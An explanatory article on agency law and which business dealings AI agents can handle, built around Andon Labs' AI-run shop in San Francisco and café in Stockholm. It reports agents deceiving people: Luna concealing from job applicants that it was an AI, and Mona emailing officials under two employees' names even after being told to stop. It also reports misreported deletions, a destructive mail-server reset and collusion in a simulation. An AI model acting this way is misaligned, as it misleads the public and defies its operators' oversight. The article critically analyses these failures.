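# What an AI agent may decide when it deals with sellers, government offices and lenders, and what an accountable human must decide

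## Acting for someone else, and answering for it

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to pursue a goal through a series of steps, such as sending emails, filling in forms and making payments, with little human direction between steps. A chatbot can draft a letter to a landlord, while an agent can also send it, read the reply and make a counter-offer. People and companies now use agents to buy goods, sign up for services, file permit applications and apply for credit.

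Each of these acts involves another party, whether a seller, a public office or a bank. Some also require a human signature, and the person who signs is responsible for what the document says. How far software can take over such dealings depends partly on the technology, but at least as much on law and ordinary commercial caution. Lawyers have centuries of experience with people who act for others.

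### One errand, three questions

Suppose that a potter tells an agent to rent and equip a small shop for no more than 40,000 dollars. The agent searches the listings, writes to landlords and bargains over the rent. It orders shelves and a card reader, applies for a business bank account and for insurance, and files for a permit to hang a sign over the door. Experiments with a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm have already put agents in roughly this position. At each step there are three questions, which people easily run together:

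- Can the agent do it?
- Will the outside party accept it from an agent?
- Should a human decide it?

The three answers can differ. The agent may fill in the bank's form without a mistake, and the bank may still turn the application down because it has to identify a living person. A landlord may settle a five-year lease by email with whoever answers, but the potter ought to decide for herself whether to commit to five years of rent. A permit office may insist on her signature for a sign that needs no thought from anyone. Ordering shelves is easy on all three counts, at least while the order is small.

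Until software could complete such an errand, nobody had to ask which parts a human should keep. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, a 2026 preprint by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, describes agents that work on a task for days or weeks, checking its state, retrying failed steps and following up. It also cites Rabanser and colleagues (2026), who ran 14 leading agents on standard tests and found that 18 months of gains in accuracy had not carried over into reliability. An agent that can solve a task often does not solve it every time.

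### Whose act is it?

The potter is the principal, the person or company on whose behalf the agent acts. The landlord, the bank and the permit office are outside parties, people or organizations that the agent deals with but that did not set it up. The deployer is whoever puts the agent to work and sets its tools, budget and instructions. Here the potter is both principal and deployer, but different parties often hold the two roles. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an earlier version of the preprint by Cheong and colleagues, gives two examples. A traveller who asks Alaska Airlines' own agent for a flight under 300 dollars is at best an outside party, even though the agent is working on her request. A novice author whose imaginary literary agency uses AI agents to pitch manuscripts may well have a legal relationship with the agency, but has none with the software.

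An agent's authority is the range of acts that the principal has allowed. The potter set a 40,000-dollar limit and asked for a small shop, so a warehouse lease is outside the agent's authority. But the landlord never saw her instructions. For such cases the law also recognises apparent authority, which is what an outside party may reasonably believe the principal has allowed, judging by the principal's own conduct. If the potter had sent a human assistant and told the landlord that he would settle the terms, she could hardly escape the lease later by producing a private note with a lower limit. Thomsons, an Australian law firm, explains that such internal limits are irrelevant unless someone has told the outside party about them. The principal therefore bears the risk of a misunderstanding. Thomsons cautions that courts developed apparent authority for human agents, that an AI agent's authority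 is harder to see, verify or challenge, and that there are few judgments to go by.

Despite the name, an AI agent is not an agent in law. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a 2006 summary of American law that courts widely treat as authoritative, defines agency as a relationship between two persons. One agrees that the other will act for her and under her control, and the other consents. Under a comment in the *Restatement*, a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent, and programs are at present "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". An AI agent is not a legal person, so it cannot owe duties, make contracts in its own name or be sued.

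Not every scholar accepts this. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, points out that the *Restatement*'s words "at present" leave room for a different rule later, and that it cites a single article in support. Some of the writers he surveys argue that agency law suits capable software rather well, because it has always dealt with assistants who use their own discretion and sometimes disobey. Simon Chesterman, a legal scholar, disagrees. A principal does not answer for what an agent does beyond its actual or apparent authority, so treating software as a true agent could release the principal when the software is out of control. The orthodox view is therefore safer for outside parties.

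English lawyers start from the same position. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group chaired by a senior judge, issued a legal statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. According to the law firm Freshfields, it says that AI systems have no legal personality and cannot be liable, so responsibility has to fall on others. The January 2026 draft identified those others as individuals or companies, responsible under ordinary legal principles, according to another firm, CMS. How courts will apply those principles is less certain because judges have decided little on the subject so far, as Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) notes.

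In law, attribution means treating an act by software as the act of a particular person or company. Without it, the landlord would have a lease with no tenant. The English statement concerns harm that nobody intended. Statutes on "electronic agents" partly settle attribution for orders and other contracts.

### Where agency law helps and where its remedies weaken

Kolt, a law professor at the Hebrew University, uses agency law to analyze AI agents, without claiming that it already binds them. He combines it with the economic theory of principal-agent problems, which arise when the person who does the work has different information or aims from the person who ordered it.

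The first problem is that the principal lacks information both before and after the work. The potter cannot easily tell in advance whether a general-purpose agent can read a commercial lease, or afterwards whether it found the best rent. A human agent has a duty to pass on facts the principal would want to know. Kolt thinks a similar duty would be reasonable for AI agents, but says researchers cannot yet establish what an AI model "knows" or whether its reports match it.

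A principal's instructions can also leave the agent a lot of discretion. Kolt borrows an example from Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, in which a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify which platform the agent may use, which customers it may approach or how it may advertise. Under the *Restatement*, a human agent must reasonably infer what the principal wants, and must sometimes ask. Kolt sees promise in agents designed to be uncertain about their principal's goals, since they would ask more often. But every question takes the principal's time, and enough of them would undo the benefit of delegating.

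Loyalty is the hardest of these ideas to apply to AI agents. The law forbids human agents to profit secretly from their role or to help the other side, because they have interests of their own. Kolt finds only limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents pursue anything like self-interest. But companies build them for profit, and an agent could use the potter's confidential plans to produce marketing or train another model. With a general duty of loyalty, she would not have to foresee and prohibit each such use in her instructions.

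So agency law describes the trouble well. Its usual remedies are less help:

- Incentives work on people who want money or fear losing it. An AI agent has no bank balance to protect, and a programmer who gave it one would create the conflict of interest that the law is trying to prevent. Besides, the agent's failing is often a lack of competence, which a bonus does not cure.
- Monitoring becomes expensive when software acts faster and in greater volume than people can follow. A second AI agent can watch the first, but it has the same kinds of weakness. Kolt does grant software one real advantage here, which is that developers can make an agent record everything it does.
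- Enforcement against a human agent means dismissal, a fine, the loss of a licence or disgrace. The owner of an AI agent can usually switch it off, at some cost if it is in the middle of important work. The other penalties have nothing to act on.

These weaknesses matter most if one tries to discipline the software itself. The people and companies around it still have money, licences and reputations, and Kolt would divide liability among designers, deployers and users according to how well each could have prevented the harm and what means each has to repair it. Control alone would be a poor test, because operators could escape liability by controlling their agents less. Kolt thinks a better model is the rule that a principal is liable for negligence in choosing, training or supervising an agent. On that model, the potter would have to account for giving an untried agent her bank details,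 even if she never saw the payment that went wrong.

### Duties that users expect

Cheong and colleagues draw a harsher conclusion from much of the same law. They argue that people who give an AI agent a goal expect it to put their interests first, protect what they tell it and report truthfully on its work. They infer this from how much people delegate to agents and how companies use the word "agent" in marketing, but have no survey of users to support it. The failures they collect are better documented. One comes from Wu and colleagues (2026), who tested 23 language models as shopping advisers, and three come from *Agents of Chaos* by Shapira and colleagues (2026), who recorded how AI agents behaved when their owners and other people gave them instructions.

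| Duty | What a human agent owes the principal | A failure with AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | To act only for the principal | Most of the 23 models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents |
| Disclosure | To pass on facts that the principal would want to know | An agent reported that it had deleted certain names, which remained in the running session |
| Care | To show the competence normal among agents in the same role | An agent reset an entire mail server in order to delete one email |
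| Obedience | To follow the principal's lawful instructions and refuse unlawful ones | Someone with a faked display name obtained administrator access |

Cheong and colleagues attribute the individual failures to a structural difference between human and AI agents. A human agent works for one principal, or for several who have all consented. An AI agent's actions depend on the company that trained the model, the company that hosts it, the developer who built the product and the user who types the request. If the potter's agent picks an expensive insurer, she cannot tell whether her own wording, a developer's hidden instruction or the training data led to that choice. A court would have the same difficulty deciding who caused the loss.

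Cheong and colleagues also do not think that the rule on employers closes the gap. An employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their work, and some scholars would make AI providers liable in the same way. Courts define that scope partly by asking whether the employee was pursuing a private purpose, and software has none. Cheong and colleagues still keep the idea behind the rule, that whoever can best manage the risk should be liable, which brings them close to Kolt's position. For now, they want builders to state plainly that their product is not a fiduciary, meaning someone legally required to put the client's interests first.

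According to the paper, the failures may look different in a year, and a better model might well leave the mail server alone. But no improvement to the model will give it property or a licence to lose.

### What the outside party wants from a human

The duties in the table protect the principal, and none of them directly benefits the landlord. Yet *Agents Aren't Agents* describes protecting outside parties as a major and often overlooked aim of agency law. Distinguishing responsibility, liability and accountability helps show what a landlord or a permit office needs. Responsibility concerns who did something, liability concerns who pays for it, and accountability concerns who must explain it, correct it and bear the consequences.

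Suppose the potter plans to sell coffee, but the agent tells the landlord that the shop will serve no food. The potter may be responsible because she gave a vague instruction, or the developer may be responsible because its model invents details. Her company may be liable to the landlord, and an insurer may end up paying. None of this yet provides an accountable human, meaning an identifiable person who can explain how the false statement came about, withdraw it and lose something if it happens again. The agent's log may help that person explain the statement but cannot be accountable in their place.

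An outside party may want a human for any of four reasons:

1. Proof of identity. A bank needs to know which living person is behind an application. An agent can forward a scan of the potter's passport, which does not show that she knows about the account.
2. A real intention to be bound. The landlord wants somebody who means to pay rent for five years, and who understood the terms before agreeing to them.
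3. A truthful statement of facts. Insurers ask about earlier claims and permit offices about measurements. They want the answers from a person who knows, or who has checked, and who risks a penalty for a false one.
4. Someone to pursue later. If the rent stops, the landlord needs a person or company with an address and some assets.

A handwritten signature from the potter, with her passport on the table, largely provided all four at once, so landlords and clerks had little reason to separate them. When an agent acts for her, some can be present without the others. Attribution can give the landlord someone to pursue, for instance, but it does not make a statement on a form true. A supplier paid in advance for a set of shelves may need none of the four. For each shop, office, bank and court in the cases below, the test is which of the four the outside party needed, and which human, if any,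 supplied it.

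## A shop in San Francisco run by an agent

Andon Market is a small shop on Union Street in San Francisco that sells books, candles, games, art prints and snacks. An AI agent named Luna manages it. Luna runs on Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 and works through email, a phone line, security cameras and a corporate card. The shop belongs to Andon Labs, a start-up whose founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, put AI agents in charge of real businesses to find out what they can and cannot do. According to the news site Observer, the founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, gave Luna $100,000 and the card, and told it to run a shop. The shop opened on April 10, 2026, according to Shop! Association's *AI Store Manager Makes Some Odd Choices*.

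Andon Labs is both principal and deployer, like the potter, but it has a different motive. According to the local news site SFist, the founders told Business Insider that they did not expect the shop to make much money. They want to measure how much autonomy an agent can responsibly have. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose in the shop beyond marketing for the start-up. The shop could serve both purposes, but the marketing purpose is a reason for caution, because most of what the public knows about Luna's decisions comes from the company's blog and interviews with its founders. Reporters have checked what they could see from the shop floor.

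### From a vending machine to a shop

Andon Labs began with Vending-Bench, a simulation from late 2024 in which a language model runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year. Every model failed at first, according to *Andon Labs lance Pion, une plateforme permettant de gérer des entreprises*, a French report on the company's history. The best of them, Claude Sonnet 3.5, emailed the FBI about a supposed financial cybercrime. By May 2025, a later model, Claude Opus 4, had beaten the human baseline.

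The first physical trial was Project Vend, in which Anthropic and Andon Labs let a model run a vending machine in Anthropic's San Francisco office. *Project Vend* (Willison, 2025) reproduces part of the instructions, which described the model as the machine's owner, told it to generate profits, and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The agent, Claudius, lost money, gave staff steep discounts and at one point claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. Anthropic thought some of the failures came from models trying too hard to be helpful, and so doing business like a friend who wants to be nice. The two companies then changed the system and added more agents, including an AI chief executive. Observer reports that the business eventually became profitable and spread to Anthropic's offices in New York and London.

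Those customers worked for the company that had built the model, and the machine was in that company's office. A shop on a public street also needs a landlord, employees and permits.

### Who decided, and who was legally bound

Luna chose the concept, the stock, the prices and the opening hours. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes Luna as effectively the chief executive. Luna found painters for the interior on Yelp, gave them instructions by phone, paid them and left a review, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting. It also applied for credit. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* lists supplier contracts among the matters Andon Labs left to the agent. *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's name 13 days after the opening,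 reports consignment deals, in which the shop pays a supplier only after the goods have sold.

Humans dealt with the lease and the permits. "We helped her a bit in the initial setup, like signing the lease," Petersson told Business Insider, adding that Luna sometimes struggled with legal matters such as permits. The table shows the full division of work. The legal party for purchases is inferred from the general rule that software cannot contract in its own name.

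| Task | Who decided | Who signed or was the legal party | Who bears the loss if it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of goods | Luna | Andon Labs, as buyer | Andon Labs, in unsold stock |
| Prices | Luna | Andon Labs, as seller | Andon Labs, in lost margin |
| Painters | Luna | Andon Labs, as customer | Andon Labs for poor work, the painter for an unpaid bill |
| Suppliers | Luna | Andon Labs | Andon Labs, or the supplier if goods on consignment do not sell |
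| Interviews and job offers | Luna | Andon Labs, as employer | Andon Labs in wages, applicants in wasted time |
| Lease | The founders | Andon Labs, as tenant | Andon Labs, for up to $270,000 in rent |
| Permits | Andon Labs, which obtained them | Andon Labs | Andon Labs |
| Payroll | Humans at Andon Labs; Luna set the shifts | Andon Labs | Andon Labs, and a worker whose pay is wrong |
| Dismissal | Luna recommended it; humans reviewed it | Andon Labs | The dismissed worker, and Andon Labs if it was unlawful |

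In an interview with Fortune (2026), Petersson spoke of zero human "decision-makers". That fairly describes how Luna stocked the shelves, but humans decided on the lease and had the final say on dismissal. Andon Labs was the legal party throughout, even where Luna decided alone. An outside party may need very little from a human. The painters, for example, had a job to do and a customer whose card worked, so of the four things a human can provide, they needed only someone to pursue if the payment failed.

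### The lease

Three years' rent at $7,500 a month comes to $270,000. Luna's whole budget was $100,000, which would have covered about 13 months' rent and left nothing for stock or wages. An agent that had to stay within that budget would have had no authority to take on the lease. The landlord therefore had to rely on Andon Labs, which provided two of the things that the potter's landlord wanted: a tenant that intended to be bound by the lease, and a company to pursue if the rent stopped.

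Press accounts and the shop's own publicity blur who holds the lease and who owns the shop. blooloop's *Andon Market*, which quotes the launch post, states clearly that Andon Labs signed the lease and then gave Luna the space to "do whatever it wanted with it". PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* says the company handed the lease itself to the agent. Andon Market's website goes further, with the words "AI-owned boutique" and a motto signed "Luna, Owner". Luna owns nothing, and it is not the tenant just because it uses the space.

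A supplier who read the website's wording might still reasonably conclude that Luna could order goods for the shop. Because Andon Labs allows that wording, Luna would probably have apparent authority for such an order, whatever private limit the company had set.

The founders also committed the shop to its lease, its largest fixed cost, before Luna had made any decisions. The lease should be left out of any judgment of Luna's performance, as a human manager who took over an expensive lease would want. Because a human signed the lease, Andon Labs did not test whether a landlord would accept one signed by an agent.

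### Job applicants who did not know

Luna advertised jobs on LinkedIn, Indeed and Craigslist and interviewed applicants itself. According to RetailWire, the interviews lasted five to 15 minutes, Luna did most of the talking, and it made offers to about half of the applicants. Two people took full-time jobs.

Backlund told Observer that Luna sometimes chose not to tell applicants they were talking to an AI. Luna explained to an Andon Labs employee that leading with this "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". When one applicant remarked in an interview that she could not see Luna's face because the camera was off, Luna replied that it was an AI and had no face. A clerk who was hired had asked whether he would speak to a human at any point in the process and was told no.

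Luna's explanation is the strongest argument against its practice. If the information would have deterred good applicants, it mattered to them, and they needed it before they gave up time for an interview or accepted a job under an AI manager. Applicants who asked got a truthful answer, but those who took the voice for a human manager had no reason to ask.

Andon Labs could have instructed Luna to say at the start of every call that it was an AI. The founders wanted to see how a model behaves when it has to make such choices, so some of the applicants took part in an experiment without knowing it. RetailWire calls the omission a possible ethics violation. The protections that Andon Labs later gave its staff did not cover applicants who weren't hired.

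### Staff with an AI manager and a human employer

Andon Labs formally employs everyone who works in the shop and guarantees their pay. "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone," the company wrote. If Luna cancels a shift, humans arrange the worker's pay. Formal employment is the clearest safeguard in the experiment, because a worker with a grievance has an employer with ordinary duties. Less than two weeks after the opening, Barmann (2026) reported one possible grievance, lower pay for women, in *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles*. Any claim for unequal pay would go to Andon Labs, whether Luna or a person had set the wage.

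In August 2026 the company announced the first dismissal, which most headlines described as an AI firing a human. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, tells a longer story:

1. Luna wrote an attendance policy for the shop.
2. One worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Over several months Luna issued warnings and arranged extra training, but took no contractual action, and it lost track of its own policy.
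3. Andon Labs intervened. It asked Luna to search its memory for the rules and then to assess whether the worker was still a good fit.
4. Luna recommended parting ways.
5. Humans at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

Petersson concluded that a human boss would probably have dismissed the worker much sooner, and that the experiment did not show AI to be more ruthless. The limited record supports him, but it covers only one case, and humans started the process. A manager told by the owners to reread the attendance rules and reconsider a particular employee can guess what they have in mind. Stan's account is therefore weak evidence of what Luna would have recommended unprompted. It is also weak evidence of whether human review would stop an unfair dismissal, because the reviewers had raised the matter themselves.

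World Journal's *AI管理商店 最後人類員工也被炒了*, which relays the San Francisco Standard, adds that the worker left the shop unattended, took the company card home and threw good merchandise away. It says Andon Labs' engineers had to investigate repeatedly before the breaches counted as grounds for dismissal under the handbook. The article also says the shop had lost its last human employee, but SFGate's reporter described a clerk at the counter in an article published in September.

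### What went wrong in the shop

Luna scheduled nobody to work on opening day and reached an employee only at the last minute. It ordered too many kinds of scented candle and too many toilet seat covers, and left the windows without displays. RetailWire reports that it falsely told NBC News that the shop sold tea, and tried to hire a painter from Afghanistan. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) lists the shop as an AI incident with realised harm to workers. Software generated the reasoning in that entry, so the entry adds little to the news reports it is based on.

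More recent errors are similar. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an *IEEE Spectrum* article in which a clerk describes how Luna checks photos of the shop floor. The agent repeatedly mistook a built-in electrical cover for a loose coaster and asked him to remove it. When Luna asks him to check something in the back, he sometimes ignores the request to avoid leaving the shop floor unattended. He says he almost feels he is running the shop himself, alongside an AI with a checklist. He also calls Luna a "decent manager" and praises its flexibility when staff need time off.

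Nearly all of these mistakes did little harm, and a person in the shop could correct them the same day. Candles don't spoil, and a clerk can leave an electrical cover where it is. The invented remark about tea did no damage in an interview, but on an application for a food permit it would be a false statement to a public office, and the staff who could correct mistakes in the shop might never see it.

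### The money

Published figures for the shop's finances appear to conflict, partly because they measure different things at different times.

| Date (2026) | Figure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| April | About $13,000 "spent" | Sources |
| April | About $13,000 lost | bzh.life, from Bloomberg |
| May | Monthly costs of about $14,300 against revenue of $6,000 to $8,000, by Luna's estimate | Observer |
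| Mid-August | $40,000 lost | World Journal, from the San Francisco Standard |
| September | $60,000 left of the $100,000 | Slashdot, from SFGate |

The two figures for April probably refer to the same money. Paint and a first stock of books are an expense on the day of purchase, but books that can still be sold are not yet a loss. The August and September figures are consistent with each other and with Luna's estimate from May, which implies a shortfall of $6,300 to $8,300 a month, or about $31,000 to $42,000 over five months.

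But that estimate looks too low. After the rent, it leaves $6,800 a month for two full-time wages, new stock and everything else. SFGate's reporter wrote that revenue lagged far behind the cost of running the AI model alone. If that was already true in May, the $14,300 cannot have covered the rent, the wages and the model together. Some costs would then have been in other accounts at Andon Labs, and the true loss would be larger than the shop's balance suggests.

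Luna predicted in April that the shop would make a profit within three months, which the founders called unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna calculated that the shop needs about $500 a day to break even. Revenue in May was roughly half that.

An SFGate reporter's visit suggests why. He was the only customer on a sunny weekday afternoon, though the shop was in a good location for passing trade. The stock resembled novelty Christmas presents. The clerk could not sell him a can of root beer and told him to pick up a telephone and order from Luna, which misheard the brand name Olipop as "lollipop". The reporter found this slower than buying from a person and no better than ordering on a screen. He also objected to the experiment's design because the agent still needed humans to rubber-stamp its decisions.

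At the rate of loss implied in May, the remaining $60,000 would last another seven to nine months, into the spring or early summer of 2027. The lease runs until 2029, and an ordinary shopkeeper with these accounts would be looking for a way out of it. Backlund hopes to keep Luna running until then and to try new models as they appear, which he can do only if Andon Labs or somebody else puts in more money.

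### Offering the same tools to other companies

On September 14, 2026, Andon Labs announced Pion, the platform on which it runs the shop, and invited others to apply for a preview. Pion gives agents email, a phone line, a browser, banking and a secure computing environment. According to *Теперь ИИ-агентам доверили самим вести бизнес* (2026), a Russian report on the launch, a supervising agent called Andonos distributes the work and reports to the user, who can step in at any level but need only set a general direction. The company had already used Pion internally for more than a year to run vending machines, radio stations, the shop and a café in Stockholm. It acknowledges that the agents still make mistakes and that the businesses on Pion still lose money.

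Andon Labs also acknowledges the risk of autonomous businesses that nobody controls, and describes automated monitoring as its top priority. One reason for concern is that Claude Opus 4.6 colluded and behaved deceptively in Vending-Bench Arena, a version of the company's simulation with several agents. Anthropic took the findings into account when it trained Opus 4.8, which behaved less deceptively. Unlike an excess of candles, collusion on prices may benefit the principal, while customers pay more.

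An agent with banking access and a phone line can place orders, hire staff and make promises on a company's behalf, but the company is still the tenant, the employer and the permit holder. In San Francisco, the duties that come with those roles fell to founders who had set up the shop to watch it, had guaranteed the wages and could tolerate a $40,000 loss. A Pion user who sets a direction and turns to other things would have the same duties to landlords and staff, but less reason to check that the agent was meeting them.

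## A café in Stockholm and its dealings with public offices

Andon Labs obtained the permits for its San Francisco shop itself, but it left much of the paperwork for its next business to the agent. Andon Café opened in Stockholm's Vasastan district on April 18, 2026, with human baristas and an AI agent called Mona as manager, according to Business Today (2026). Mona first ran on Google's Gemini. By June the company had moved it to OpenAI's GPT 5.5, apparently to compare how the two run a business, as a barista explains in Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026).

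The experiment again began with a lease that Andon Labs had signed. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona analysed the lease and listed the tasks to be done. The critical ones included registering the food business, getting the landlord's approvals and meeting the deadline for a $13,000 deposit. The company's brief instructions to Mona, according to the news agency AP, were to run the café profitably, be friendly and easygoing, work out the operational details and ask for new tools if necessary. Under those instructions, a police permit was an operational detail, like the electricity and internet contracts that Mona also set up.

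The café has done badly as a business. In June a screen on its wall showed that it had 18,486 kronor left of the 300,000 (about $28,000) it started with. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*, reported in November that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days, running the AI model cost as much as the café took in, or more.

Much of the trouble came from Mona's dealings with suppliers. It missed its main wholesaler's deadline five times, placed ten orders with another supplier within 48 hours, and bought 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. In *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' admission that Mona often sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to change or cancel a mistaken order. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs told AP that old orders drop out of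 the agent's context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, so it forgets what it has bought. Andon Labs pays for surplus eggs itself, whereas a mistaken form takes up an official's time at public expense.

### Preparing, submitting and vouching

A public filing is a form or document that a person or company gives to a public office to register something, get permission or report what the law requires. Making one involves three acts. Preparing means collecting the facts and filling in the form. Submitting means sending it through a channel the office accepts. Vouching means declaring that the contents are true and answering for them if they aren't. When the potter applies for her sign, she does all three herself, so she has no reason to tell them apart. When a client uses an accountant, the accountant prepares the return and often submits it, but the client still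 has to vouch for it by signing.

Public offices may require a human to take part in a filing in different ways. An online service may accept only an electronic identity, a digital credential tied to one living person. The form may end in an attestation, a signed statement that certain facts are true, with penalties if it is false. For some licences, the office examines the applicant personally, including their past conduct and finances. Many filings have none of these requirements, so an agent only has to complete the form.

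### Food registration and tables on the street

Registering a food business is one of the lighter duties. Under the EU's 2004 food hygiene regulation, a food business must notify the authority of each of its premises, and the authority registers them. An ordinary café does not need the prior inspection and approval that the regulation requires for many meat plants, for example. The Northern Voices' *When Your Boss Is a Bot* cites the Swedish Food Agency's rule that cafés must register before they open and can face sanctions if they don't.

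AP writes that Mona secured permits for food handling and outdoor seating. Dagens PS's Swedish report *Stockholms-fiket som drivs av AI-Mona* quotes Hanna Petersson as saying that the agent applied for the permits a new café needs. The claim comes from the company. It is unclear how the agent submitted the food registration and whether an employee had to log in for it.

Emrah Karakaya, an associate professor of industrial economics at Stockholm's KTH Royal Institute of Technology, asked in AP's report who would be to blame if a customer got food poisoning. EU food law largely settles this by making the food business operator, the natural or legal person who controls the business, responsible for selling safe food. For the café, that is the company that runs it, no matter who or what ordered the ingredients. Inspectors can identify the company from its registration, but registration does not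 ensure that anybody checks the temperature of a fridge that the manager cannot touch. Karakaya worries more broadly about businesses that lack the organization to catch such mistakes.

The café needed a police permit for its outdoor tables. In Sweden, the police decide on private use of streets and squares after consulting the municipality. Mona applied through the police's online service, which did not require BankID, the country's usual electronic ID. The agent attached a sketch it had generated, although it had never seen the street. The police returned the application for revision, and the agent later obtained the permit.

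Mona could submit the application because the service did not require a person to do it, but it could not prepare the application properly because it could not see the pavement. The sketch in such an application is a statement of fact that officials use to judge whether a wheelchair can get past the tables. Nobody who knew the street seems to have checked the drawing before it was submitted, though a barista could have measured the pavement in fifteen minutes. The police caught this one, but they might have accepted a more plausible drawing with invented measurements, and pedestrians would then have discovered the error.

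A BankID login would have put an employee's name on the application, and that employee might have been more careful. But it would not have solved the problem, because a person can log in and send a drawing without looking at it.

### A login that belongs to one person

Swedes use BankID, which a consortium of banks developed, to log in to banks and public offices and to sign documents. Monperrus, a software researcher in Stockholm, describes it as dominant, almost a monopoly. A bank issues a BankID to an individual with a Swedish personal identity number, and the terms of use allow only that individual to use it. Because BankID identifies people rather than companies, a company deals with an office through a representative who logs in with a personal BankID. The office can then check the company register to see whether that person may sign for the company.

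An agent can prepare a form for a service that requires BankID, but it cannot log in because it has no BankID of its own. An employee might give the agent their phone and security code, which would break the terms of use, or log in and let the agent take over the session. Either way, the office would see a real person's name on a filing that person may never have read. The office could hold that person responsible, but it might wrongly assume that they knew what the filing said.

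EU law makes a similar distinction between people and companies. Under the eIDAS Regulation, the EU's 2014 law on electronic identification and trust services, only a natural person can create an electronic signature, while a company or other legal person uses an electronic seal. A qualified signature, the strictest type, has the same legal effect as a handwritten one. A qualified seal creates a presumption that the document came from the company and that nobody has altered it since, but a company can seal a document that none of its staff has read.

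A seal therefore suits an agent rather well. A company can let an automated system seal its invoices, and an agent with access to the seal could do the same with a permit application. The office would know whose filing it was, which would largely settle attribution. But the seal may not be enough where the law requires a signature. According to a recital in the regulation, an authorised representative's qualified signature should be acceptable wherever a transaction requires a company's qualified seal, but the regulation has no provision that lets a seal replace a signature.

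Giving the agent a person's signing key is not a good way round this, because an advanced or qualified signature must be created using data that the signatory can, with a high level of confidence, use under their sole control. A key that an agent can use while the signatory is asleep is hard to describe in those terms.

### A statement under penalty

American tax returns are a clear example of what vouching involves. Federal law requires a return to include a written declaration made under penalties of perjury. Individual taxpayers declare that they have examined the return and that, to the best of their knowledge and belief, it is true, correct and complete. Anyone who wilfully signs a return without believing it to be true in every material matter commits a felony and risks up to three years in prison. For a corporation, an officer such as the president or treasurer signs.

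Taxpayers can leave the other two acts to someone else. Software has filled in returns for decades, and firms authorised by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, transmit them. A taxpayer can also use Form 8879 to let such a firm enter the PIN that serves as the electronic signature, but must first declare, again under penalties of perjury, that they have examined a copy of the return. Another person may sign for the taxpayer only in limited circumstances, such as illness or a long absence abroad, and the taxpayer remains responsible.

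When someone is paid to prepare a tax return, the individual with primary responsibility for its accuracy must also sign it and give an identification number issued by the IRS. A preparer who understates the tax by taking an unreasonable position faces a penalty of $1,000 or half the fee, whichever is greater, and a higher penalty for wilful or reckless conduct. An accountant who uses an agent still signs as the preparer and can still be penalised. A taxpayer who uses an agent at home may have no paid preparer, and is then the only person vouching for the return.

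A company that sells an agent for preparing tax returns is harder to classify. The law exempts those who only provide typing or other mechanical assistance. An agent that decides which deductions to claim does considerably more than that, so the company cannot safely assume it is exempt.

These rules do not stop an agent from doing the arithmetic or sorting the receipts. But a person must read the result and risk prosecution over it, because an agent cannot be prosecuted.

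### A licence holder who must be fit

Under Sweden's Alcohol Act of 2010, applicants for a licence to serve alcohol must show the municipality that their personal and financial circumstances make them suitable to run the business. As a rule, they must also pass a test on alcohol law. When a company applies, the municipality assesses the people behind it. Once the licence is granted, the licence holder or a designated person must be on the premises during serving hours. The designated person must be at least 20 years old and suitable for the task.

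An agent might well pass the written test, but the test is meant to check what the people responsible know. The agent has no past conduct or tax debts for the municipality to examine, and it cannot be present when a guest has had too much to drink. It can still collect the lease, the floor plan and the accounts for the application, which is probably most of the work.

The table shows who does each of the three acts in each case. Where it lists an agent, either Mona did the task or the rule doesn't prevent an agent from doing it.

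| Filing | Who can prepare it | Who can submit it | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration of the café as a food business | An agent | Mona, by Andon Labs' account | The company that operates the café |
| Outdoor seating, through the police service | An agent, with facts from someone who has seen the street | An agent, since the service did not require BankID | The applicant company |
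| Form behind a BankID login | An agent | The holder of the BankID | The person who signs |
| Document with a company's electronic seal | An agent | An agent with access to the seal | The company, for the document's origin |
| US individual tax return | An agent | An authorised firm, with the taxpayer's permission | The taxpayer, and any paid preparer |
| Swedish alcohol licence | An agent, for the supporting documents | Depends on the municipality's service | The applicant and the people behind the company |

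### Emails in two colleagues' names

Mona's most serious failure, reported by PYMNTS, was writing to the alcohol licensing department in the name of an Andon Labs employee. The agent reasoned that officials would respond faster to a human name. After the company told it to stop, it did the same under another employee's name.

Mona may have been right that officials answer faster when a message carries a human name. If so, the deception is worse, because the officials care who is writing and Mona used that preference to mislead them. Luna had reasoned similarly when it hid from job applicants that it was an AI. Mona was more open with applicants. According to Nextgov/FCW, the first line of its job advertisement said that an AI was doing the hiring.

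How much the false names mattered depends on what the emails contained. Asking about the department's opening hours under a false name would have done little harm. A statement in support of an application would have been more serious, because the department has to judge the people behind the business, and an official might have relied on an assurance that the named employee never gave.

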